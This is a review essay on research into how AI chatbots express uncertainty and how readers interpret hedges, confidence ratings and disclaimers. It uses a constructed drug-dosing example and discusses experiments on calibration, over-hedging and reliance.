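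The models generally chose the same phrase when given the same input again. But their choices often contradicted their own ordering, for example by calling one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They also did considerably worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. The problem remained when the prompt supplied the central value and a measure of spread, so that the models had no statistics to work out. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in putting the numbers into words.

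The scoring may exaggerate that difficulty, because it penalizes a model for leaving some of the seven phrases unused. The likelihood phrases come from the IPCC, which reserves "virtually certain" for probabilities of at least 99% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 1% or less. The test values ran only from 5% to 95%, so a model that applied the IPCC's definitions perfectly would have used neither phrase and lost marks for it. Similarly, none of the predictions was scattered enough to be called "completely uncertain".

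### What readers make of an AI system's "I am not sure"

In the experiments by Belem and colleagues, people only had to say what a phrase meant. Someone reading an AI answer has to judge whether the answer is right, and the hedge is one clue among several. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) measured that judgment. The models it studied are now old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, PaLM 2 from 2023, and GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, from 2024.

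The 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the US, each saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and usually its explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to the participants.

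In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' default wording. In the second, 179 people read answers in nine versions. Each version opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or words close to these, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, the participants' estimates were lowest after "not sure" and highest after "sure".

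The phrases in the second experiment did not depend on the model's confidence, so overall they carried no information about which answers were right. To estimate the effect of matching the phrase to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between.

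The table compares the three sources of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability given and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Model confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
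| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the default wording, readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones far less well than was possible from the models' own confidence on the same questions. Wording matched to that confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the gap, using only three phrases.

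The matched condition was selected from a larger experiment, so these participants did not use a system whose hedges were reliable. If they had, they might have learned to pay more attention to the hedges, or stopped noticing them. The team also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the outcome look somewhat better than it should. For GPT-3.5, though, the average AUROC over all the cut-offs the team tried was 0.65, above the 0.59 for default wording.

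The prompts also changed more than the opening words. When asked to explain why it was unsure, a model sometimes gave worse reasons. In one published example, the correct answer was A, but GPT-3.5 began by saying it was not sure the answer was A and ended by stating that it was D. Readers who doubted that explanation may have been reacting to the contradiction. A further experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their original explanations at each level of confidence. The matched AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.69, so the gain does not seem to depend on the models giving worse reasons when asked to sound unsure.

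The calibration figures for GPT-4o mini may also partly reflect how the questions were selected. The model answered 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those that participants saw, because the researchers had picked questions to cover every level of model confidence evenly. A reader who expected the usual accuracy would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. For the other two models, the selection lowered accuracy much less, and it cannot explain why readers were so much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

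Long explanations made readers more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and the versions with no explanation about 9. Across the three models, people gave the highest probabilities to answers with long explanations and the lowest to answers with none. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the team's statistical test gave evidence of no real difference. Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% judged GPT-3.5's answers about as well as those who rated it lower, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.58.

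### What users think "confidence" means

A developer could print a confidence rating beside the answer without changing the answer's wording. Little research has examined how people respond to such signals. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers on how AI systems communicate certainty, with 151 participants on average. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study by a team from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, who carried out interviews, a survey and an experiment in the first half of 2025.

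In one interview study, all eight participants, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence rating would mean. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings within one interview.

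These readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose "85% confident" appears under the advice on quastrolin. A carer who takes it as the chance that the answer is right will expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. A carer who takes it as the share of the text that is accurate will trust most of the advice but assume some detail is wrong, perhaps the remark about drowsiness. A carer who thinks the system has already looked up the dose will see no reason to open the leaflet. Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is, but enough to show that people can interpret a bare percentage in different ways.

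The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident, and 59% said the same for everyday information. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked an answer. The results don't show whether they distrusted such ratings or had never thought to ask for them.

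In the experiment, each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The answer came with no indicator, source icons alone, or one of four signals of high or low confidence: a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, then learned whether it was correct and rated the chatbot again.

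Before the reveal, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked with low confidence at 3.62. The analysis detected no difference in the size of this effect between the four signals, even though one changed from 30% to 85% and another only from "low" to "high". If 1 on the scale meant certainly wrong and 5 certainly right, a reader who fully believed the percentages would have rated the 85% answers 2.2 points above the 30% ones. Participants were not simply relying on their own knowledge instead, since they rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63), even though the wrong plant advice recommended daily watering and the wrong starting dose of labetalol was five times the right one.

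Most interviewees had preferred percentages to text labels because percentages seemed exact. In the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust in the chatbot and text labels the highest, though the difference was small. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since half of the answers were wrong by design. Participants also rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, whichever indicator accompanied them. Every medical answer, right or wrong, advised consulting a healthcare professional, so the lower ratings could come from the topic or from this disclaimer.

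Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or overall impression. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The small effect of confidence indicators before participants knew is the more serious finding, because a warning is meant to help readers who don't yet know the truth, such as the carer deciding about the dose. However, people who saw only one example couldn't learn whether the ratings were reliable.

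Warren and colleagues also report that trust fell more after high-confidence answers (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41 points), with right and wrong answers combined. They suggest that a confident error breaks an expectation the indicator created, and interviewees said they would react badly to such an error. But high-confidence answers started with higher ratings, so their ratings would also have fallen more if the indicator had stopped mattering after the reveal. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence that people punish confident errors.

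### What an unhedged answer conveys

Models leave most of their wrong answers unhedged, so readers usually have to judge from a plain statement. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the default wording was often a plain statement, and readers' estimates were generally too high. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, help explain where such estimates come from. In six of their seven experiments, people watched an agent make choices without comment and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100.

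In the first experiment, the agent had to find a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. The 113 observers could also see the patches. They thought the agent was more confident when it answered faster and when the pattern was easier to see, if it chose correctly. When it chose wrongly, they thought it was slightly less confident if the pattern was easier to see. These are sensible rules for judging people, who tend to answer quickly when they are sure.

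The observers applied the same rules to a robot but rated its confidence higher overall, at 54 against 46 for another person, although the researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way. The difference remained when the machine was a "computer algorithm" with no picture (57 against 48) and when the task was to choose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population (63 against 59). In an experiment on advice, participants also changed their minds more often when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. The overall difference disappeared only when the agents had to name the emotion on a face.

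That exception suggested that people see machines as confident when they expect them to be good at the task. The last experiment tested this. Observers first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after each choice. Then the feedback stopped, and both algorithms were right about 65% of the time. Observers still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, at 59 against 55. The effect is small, but because the researchers created the belief that one algorithm was better, it is good evidence that a reputation for accuracy raises the confidence people perceive in later answers.

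None of these agents wrote prose, so applying the results to chatbots involves some guesswork. A question about a maximum dose looks easy, because the answer is a single number that somebody must have written down. If the carer reasons as the observers did, a quick reply of "40 mg" will sound confident. But a chatbot's speed depends on factors such as the length of the answer and the load on the servers, and its writing is about as fluent whether or not the figure is reliable. The cues that work for people are therefore of little use in judging the risk that a chatbot is wrong.

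Speed may not work in the same direction in a chat. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports that participants who waited 9 or 20 seconds for an answer rated the AI system more favourably than those who got the same content in 2 seconds, and that they took the pause as a sign of thinking. People can think well of an answer without judging its author to be confident, so the two results can both be right. In either case, people read meaning into a delay that was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

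The system's past record is a better guide, but only for similar questions. A carer who has had months of good answers about recipes and letters may rely on that record when the system gives a dose of "40 mg" without qualification, and so underestimate the chance that the dose is wrong.

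## How a warning gets lost in a long or heavily hedged answer

An AI system can express doubt about the 40 mg figure in words the carer understands and still fail to warn them. The carer may miss the warning in a long answer, or discount it because the system warns about everything.

### Ways of burying a doubt

The examples here are constructed, like quastrolin itself. The most familiar form is the same hedge on every claim:

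> Quastrolin may be taken with food. It may cause drowsiness. With reduced kidney function, the limit may be 40 mg a day.

The first "may" gives permission, the second means that some patients get drowsy, and only the third expresses doubt. A pharmacist would easily tell them apart, but to the carer all three sentences sound equally cautious.

A disclaimer such as "This information may be inaccurate or incomplete" has much the same effect on the whole answer. A carer who takes it literally has to look everything up, and a carer with time to check only one thing gets no help choosing which.

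Sometimes the hedge is in the right sentence but its scope is unclear:

> The limit is probably 40 mg a day for moderate impairment and half that for severe impairment.

"Probably" may apply to both limits or only to the first. If the system is sure of the 40 mg limit but unsure about halving it, the sentence leads the carer to check the wrong number.

A doubt can also come too late, after a confident summary:

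> In short, 40 mg a day is a safe limit. [Five paragraphs follow on side effects, missed doses and storage.] Sources differ on the cutoff for severe impairment, so the limit may be lower.

A carer who stops reading once the question seems answered will miss a warning in the last sentence, and one who reads to the end still has to realise that the warning retracts the answer in the first sentence.

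Several hedges on one claim make it hard to judge how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a reader takes "I think" and "probably" to mean 70% each. "I think it is probably 40 mg" could then express the same 70% estimate twice, or a 70% chance that the 70% estimate is right, which could put the chance of 40 mg being correct as low as 49%. A reader who checks whenever the chance of error exceeds 40% would use the figure at 70% but look it up at 49%.

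Finally, some hedges are only polite. In "You might want to check the leaflet before giving it", "might" softens the instruction and may not express any doubt that the carer should check. A carer who takes the word literally will treat the check as optional.

### What overuse does to the reader's estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why overuse harms even a careful reader. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the chance that an answer is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

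odds after seeing a hedge = odds before × (share of wrong answers with a hedge ÷ share of right answers with a hedge)

If a system hedges the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. A hedge is informative only to the extent that the two shares differ.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong, so the odds that an answer is wrong are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The system hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Wrong answers are therefore six times as likely to be hedged, so the odds that a hedged answer is wrong are 6 × 0.25, or 1.5, which is a 60% chance. Counting gives the same result, because the system hedges 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones. The table compares this system with three others that make the same number of errors. All the numbers are invented.

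| Hedging habit | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60% | 10% |
| Extra hedges on right answers | 120 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 27% | 14% |
| Equally often on both | 120 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 20% | 20% |
| On every answer | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 20% | no such answers |

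The first three systems hedge the same 120 wrong answers, so a test that counted only warnings on errors would rate them equal. But they are not equally useful to a reader for whom the effort of checking is 30% of the loss it might prevent. With the selective system, this reader should check every hedged answer and would find 120 errors. The second system adds 240 hedges, each of which might have seemed a harmless precaution, and as a result only 27% of its hedged answers are wrong. That is too few to make checking worthwhile, so the reader finds no errors.

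When a warning is poorly placed, readers can miss it and take the answer as safe. Suppose they notice only half of the selective system's warnings. They see 100 warnings, 60 of them on wrong answers, so a warning still means a 60% chance of error. But 140 of the other 900 answers are wrong, so the error rate among answers that seem safe rises from 10% to nearly 16%. Moving the warnings to a better place would fix this, but it would do little for an overused hedge, which readers already see but have little reason to act on.

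Real systems fall between these cases. The hedging rates Sadi and colleagues recorded give a ratio of about 2.2. Some products hedge so often that a hedge can't mean much. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched two large collections of real conversations for words of doubt and found them in 62% of the answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot. If one answer in five were wrong and every wrong answer contained such words, a hedged answer would still have only a 32% chance of being wrong. But long answers contain many sentences, and a hedge on the right one can be useful even when most answers contain a hedge somewhere.

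### Noncommittal answers and disclaimers in health advice

Chatbots' health answers in 2023 often combined several of these forms. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi, 2023) introduced UPHILL, a set of 1,945 health claims, some true, some false and some made up by the team. In October 2023 the team put the claims to InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot. When asked neutrally about false claims, such as the claim that vegetarians are unaffected by COVID, the models agreed in between 23% and 32% of their answers.

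The team then read 100 of these wrong answers from each model. The agreement was conditional in 89% of ChatGPT's answers and 64% of GPT-4's, often with a remark that studies were at an early stage. Most of these conditional answers were long and hedged, and took no clear position. A generic disclaimer advising the reader to consult medical professionals appeared in 25% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, 28% of GPT-4's and 32% of Bing Copilot's.

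Kaur and colleagues counted disclaimers on answers that agreed with false claims but not on answers that rejected them, so the study can't show whether answers with disclaimers were more likely to be wrong. Even if disclaimers appeared only on wrong answers, at least two thirds of those answers had none. The noncommittal answers are harder to judge. Partial agreement is a fair reply when the evidence is mixed, but these claims had already failed a fact-check. The GPT-3.5-based program that sorted the answers was also unreliable for replies that partly supported and partly refuted a claim. Kaur and colleagues did not test readers and say that the effect of the disclaimers on users, if any, is unknown.

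Since then, one kind of disclaimer has nearly disappeared. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for statements that the system is not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

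The decline reported by Sharma and colleagues doesn't cover advice to consult a doctor, which they did not count. The UPHILL team counted exactly that advice, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changes from year to year. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

Whether readers lost anything depends on where the disclaimers used to appear. GPT-3.5 Turbo put them on 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, so a carer asking about a dose would almost never have seen one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, put them on 99% of its answers about test results, so they could not help readers tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. In a second test, the models added disclaimers more often when interpreting high-risk medical images,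 such as malignant skin lesions, than low-risk ones. This is useful because mistakes about serious conditions do more harm, but it doesn't show the patient whether the model has misread the image.

Hedging everything has a drawback besides making the hedges uninformative. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of instruction a cautious legal department might add to a chatbot, telling the model to avoid definitive claims and to use words such as "may", "might" and "evidence suggests" "instead of stating facts directly". Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 40 questions with and without the instruction, and GPT-4o compared each pair of answers.

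With the instruction, GPT-4o's ratings of how comprehensive the answers were fell by 26.4% for Llama and 26.8% for Qwen. It rated the answers written without the instruction higher in 95% of the pairs for Llama and 100% for Qwen. The instruction did not ask for shorter or simpler answers. If the same thing happened to the advice on quastrolin, the answer could leave out the difference between moderate and severe impairment, which the carer needs to check the dose.

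Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues don't claim that hedging is uniquely harmful. Banning commas did as much damage to Llama as hedging did and far more to Qwen, and asking for a professional tone led to losses of 12.6% and 20.2%. They argue that these models have learned to be thorough in one habitual style and plan a much less thorough answer when an instruction rules that style out. When the models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without the word "the", they kept between 59% and 96% of the original length. The researchers did not try this with hedging.

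A language model also rated the answers in the hedging test, and it may have marked them down just for sounding unsure. Ten people rated answers for the comma ban and similar rules, and their scores agreed well with the automatic ones, but they did not rate the hedged answers. Both models date from 2024 and are much smaller than those behind current commercial chatbots. Nobody in the study used a hedged answer to make a decision.

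### Evidence on position and number

Experiments that vary only the position or number of hedges in an AI answer are hard to find. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) varied the position of a disclaimer. Fifty-two people read short passages about finance, medicine or AI with no disclaimer, one in small type at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. For each passage, they rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

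The average ratings of the disclaimer's influence were 3.12 with no disclaimer, 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the analysis detected no effect of placement. People who had seen no disclaimer reported nearly as much influence from it as everyone else, so the question can hardly have measured that influence. The passages were also only about 80 to 110 words long, too short for a warning to get lost in. Todkar argues that disclaimers can raise trust by making a system look honest, but supports this only with a few written comments. The published trust ratings are broken down by topic and by whether a passage used persuasive phrases, but not by whether it had a disclaimer.

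*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) instead varied how much of an answer was marked as uncertain. Participants answered eight questions using AI responses, half of them wrong, that marked uncertainty on single words, on parts of the reasoning, on the whole response or not at all. This is closer to the problem of the carer who can't tell which number is doubtful, but it doesn't show what happens when a writer moves the same hedge from the first line to the last.

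The belief that a late warning gets lost rests mainly on the reasonable assumption that many people stop reading early. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give that belief some indirect support, since longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer without helping them spot errors.

The closest evidence on whether extra hedges weaken a warning is a finding in psychology that irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. In *The dilution effect*, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to make predictions about others from short descriptions. Adding irrelevant details made the predictions less extreme. Such details have a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule they should change nothing, but people seem to average what they read. A carer who does this would be less alarmed by "my sources disagree on the cutoff" if it appeared among cautious remarks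 about food and drowsiness.

The effect probably carries over to a reader's estimate of the chance of error, which is also a judgment from mixed evidence. It is less useful for predicting how readers respond to a direct instruction, such as "Check this number in the leaflet", because they can follow it without weighing it against the rest of the answer.

### Warnings in other fields

People respond less to alarms that are often false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task, set off alarms while they worked, and varied the share of alarms that were genuine. Most participants' response rate roughly matched that share. If readers of AI answers behaved the same way, they would check 60% of the hedged answers from the selective system in the table and find 72 of the 120 hedged errors. If the system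 also put extra hedges on right answers, they would check 27% of the hedged answers and find about 33 of those errors.

Those percentages may not apply to chatbots, because the people in the experiment had some way of knowing how reliable the alarms were. A chatbot user who doesn't check hedged answers may never learn how often the hedges are justified. Such a user might ignore hedges simply because they are familiar, or keep obeying hedges that are almost always unnecessary.

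Drug safety alerts are a closer match, because a computer attaches a warning to one prescription. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed research on these alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many overrides were presumably correct, for example when a patient had already taken two drugs together for years without trouble. A high override rate therefore shows that most alerts did not change the prescription, but it does not show how many good warnings clinicians missed.

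An alert interrupts the doctor, who has to dismiss it, whereas a reader can pass over a chatbot's "may" without deciding anything. That should make hedges easier to ignore, although they may also be less irritating. Doctors can also use their own knowledge to sort useful alerts from useless ones, while the carer has much less knowledge to draw on and is more likely to treat all the hedges alike.

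Radiologists also use empty hedges. A report may say that the scan "cannot exclude" a fracture, which is true of nearly any scan. The doctor who reads it has to guess whether the radiologist saw something suspicious, in which case the patient needs another test, or only meant that scans have limits, in which case the patient may need no further test. Khorasani, Bates and colleagues (2003), in *Is terminology used effectively to convey diagnostic certainty in radiology reports?*, found little agreement among doctors about how much certainty common phrases in such reports convey.

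AI answers can have the same ambiguity, because it comes from the wording. "I can't rule out a lower limit" could mean that one of the system's sources gives a lower limit, or that the system has found nothing either way. Doctors can resolve the ambiguity more easily, because they can telephone the radiologist and, over the years, learn which colleagues use the phrase out of habit. A chatbot user can ask a follow-up question, but trying to learn how the system uses a phrase is less promising, because Liu and Cohan found that models don't attach stable levels of confidence to particular phrases.

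### The case for broad caveats

Developers have good reasons to warn about everything. A general caveat covers errors in answers the model doesn't identify as doubtful, which selective hedging misses. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Even the selective system in the table leaves 80 wrong answers unhedged, and readers may trust those answers more because the system hedges others.

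The developer also doesn't know who is reading. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found that among people who saw only a standard disclaimer, those with less understanding of language models trusted them more for health information and were more confident about deciding when to rely on them. A nurse might not need a reminder that the system makes mistakes, but the people who most need one may be the least likely to look for it.

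A warning is also worth including when harm is rare but severe, because a false sense of safety about one dose could do more harm than many unnecessary checks of the leaflet. The carer should look up the quastrolin dose every time, so the warning doesn't need to separate right answers from wrong ones.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment that offers some support for this view. Four hundred people answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the same disclaimer with all the advice, so it gave no indication of which advice was good. This group still became better at using good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jar estimates.

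A likely reason is that the disclaimer prompted people to judge for themselves which advice was right. Someone can reread a logic question and test the advice against it, but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. If so, a broad caveat can help when the reader has a way to check the answer and is already willing to think about the problem. The carer with a leaflet is in that position, but someone asking a chatbot to interpret a rash may not be.

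General warnings can also put people off good advice. Across the three methods that Bo and colleagues tested, including a disclaimer, people generally followed less of the bad advice but also less of the good. We would expect this from Bayes' rule when a warning is the same on every answer. Such a warning can make readers more cautious overall, but any improvement in telling good answers from bad has to come from the readers themselves.

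More detailed general warnings have the same limitation. Zhou, Tu and colleagues showed each of 500 people either the standard disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of language models. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained how the errors arise. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. Overall, they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the system; confidence rose only among people who knew more about AI, and it fell among people who enjoy analytical thinking less.

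Lower trust may still be an improvement for people who had trusted the system too much, and the cards reduced trust most among people who knew less about AI. But participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which is far more attention than people give a line under a chat window. The comparison group also saw a disclaimer, so the study can't show whether an ordinary disclaimer has any effect. The study measured opinions about using AI for health questions and didn't require anyone to decide whether to check a particular answer.

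The evidence from everyday use is correlational. Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to ask for support or dispute an answer when it came with a disclaimer, but systems may add disclaimers mainly to answers that people would question anyway. The records also contain only what users typed back to the chatbot, not whether they looked anything up elsewhere.

The remaining argument is legal. Kaur and colleagues suggest that advice to consult a professional may satisfy a legal requirement, whether or not it helps the reader. A company obviously wants to be able to show that it warned its users, much as "cannot exclude" protects a radiologist from being accused of missing something. That calls for a clear warning that users will see, but it gives the company no obvious reason to put "may" in front of facts the system is sure of, which adds nothing to the warning and makes the doubtful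 facts harder to find. A developer could meet most of these concerns by having the system tell every user who asks about a dose to check it in the leaflet, and hedge only the figures that are in doubt.

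## What users do after reading a hedge

A carer who reads "I'm not sure, but the limit seems to be 40 mg" can give that dose, look it up, hold off, or ring a pharmacist. Ratings of how accurate an answer seems don't show which the carer would choose. Some experiments have recorded what people do, mostly with answers the researchers prepared in advance. Preparing the answers lets researchers decide how many are wrong and which ones include a hedge, but participants can't ask a follow-up question and have little at stake.

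### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave US crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer and that a web search would not immediately settle. The team preregistered its design and hypotheses, and kept 404 participants after excluding 252 responses. All participants could use sources other than the AI system. One group of 114 had only those sources, while the rest also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. For 104 of them, the answers contained no added hedges. For 92, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the other 94, half opened with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

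The prepared answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, with light editing. Four were right and four were wrong. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the system 80.9% of the time. Agreement was 74.8% among those who saw the first-person hedge "I'm not sure", a statistically significant difference, and 77.6% among those who saw the general hedge "It's not clear", a difference that could be due to chance. People's final answers were correct 63.9% of the time without hedges, 72.8% with the first-person hedge and 67.9% with the general one. Only the improvement with the first-person hedge was significant. People with no AI system got 74.2% right, but the system the other groups used was wrong half the time.

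To see whether people had stopped relying on wrong answers only, Kim and colleagues split the results by whether the system was right. They had not registered this analysis, so it is more tentative. Each question had only two possible answers, which means that their accuracy figures convert directly into rates of agreement:

| Group | Answers | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
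|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | All | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| "I'm not sure" | Unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| "I'm not sure" | Hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| "It's not clear" | Unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| "It's not clear" | Hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI system | Not shown | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Hedges made people rely less on right answers as well as wrong ones. In the first-person group, hedges lowered agreement with wrong answers by 8 percentage points and with right answers by 3. In the general group, the drops were 15 and 12 points. People still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers, while people with no AI system gave the same wrong answers only 35% of the time.

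The first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") seems to have made people more cautious about the whole system. Participants who saw it accepted unhedged wrong answers 56% of the time, compared with 67% both for those who saw the general hedge ("It's not clear") and for those who never saw a hedge. This may be why agreement with hedged and unhedged answers differed less in the first-person group. Overall agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4% when "I'm not sure" was present, which was not significant, and from 84.7% to 70.9% when "It's not clear" was present, which was.

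The participants' explanations fit this account. When the researchers asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the general group. People in the general group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. A carer who thinks the system is weak has reason to doubt its advice about food as well as the dose, while one who thinks kidney dosing is a hard subject may doubt only the dose.

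However, the study doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" is the better warning. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedging groups, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Willingness to use the system did differ, averaging 2.91 out of 5 with the first-person hedge, 3.36 with the general one and 3.25 with none. The hedges also replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of each answer, so some of the effect may come from people having to read further to find the system's answer.

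People checked answers themselves a little more after a hedge. In the first-person group, the share who reported searching the web rose from 23.0% for unhedged answers to 34.1% for hedged ones. The rise in the general group, from 19.2% to 26.9%, was not significant. Clicks on the system's own links did not increase in the first-person group. Having an AI answer at all made a much larger difference. Without the system, 92.9% of people searched the web, compared with 19.1% of those who saw its answers without hedges.

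### Plain statements and a few confident errors

People can't learn when to trust a system from hedges that appear at random. Zhou and colleagues tested reliable hedges, then slightly unreliable ones, using prepared answers attributed to an AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about national capitals that participants were unlikely to know, so that they would have to judge the answers by their wording.

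In the first experiment, 25 people saw 106 questions, each followed by only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" and about as often after plain statements. After hedges, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

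These percentages would probably be less extreme in ordinary use. Participants saw no actual answers, so they had only the wording to go on, and "looking it up" only meant selecting an option. The result for plain statements still matters because models don't hedge most of their wrong answers. If the system writes only "40 mg", the carer is likely to treat the figure much as if the system had said it was certain.

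Three further experiments each had 25 new participants and ran for 50 rounds. Participants now saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each choice whether the answer was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. Half of the answers were wrong.

In the reliable version, Marvin sounded certain whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong. People relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones in the early rounds. After about 20 rounds, those figures were 99% and nearly 1%. People can evidently learn to use hedges very well if the hedges are perfect and feedback is immediate.

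In the overconfident version, Marvin also gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. People chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable by then. In a third version, Marvin instead hedged on five right answers in the early rounds. People chose correctly 66% of the time in those rounds but 98% later, so a few needless hedges did no lasting harm.

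Zhou and colleagues describe the early mistakes in the overconfident version as overreliance, because people relied on 81% of the confident answers when only 66% were right. But under the scoring rule, relying on a confident answer earned about a third of a point on average, and looking up the answer earned nothing. Relying on every confident answer was therefore best for someone who didn't know the capitals, so the early losses came mainly from Marvin's wording.

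The later losses are harder to excuse. People in this version relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first experiment, even though every hedged answer was wrong. That can explain only about a third of the accuracy they lost in the last 30 rounds. The rest presumably came from looking up confident answers that were right. Five confident errors seem to have made people less willing to use the wording as a guide, whether it was hedged or confident.

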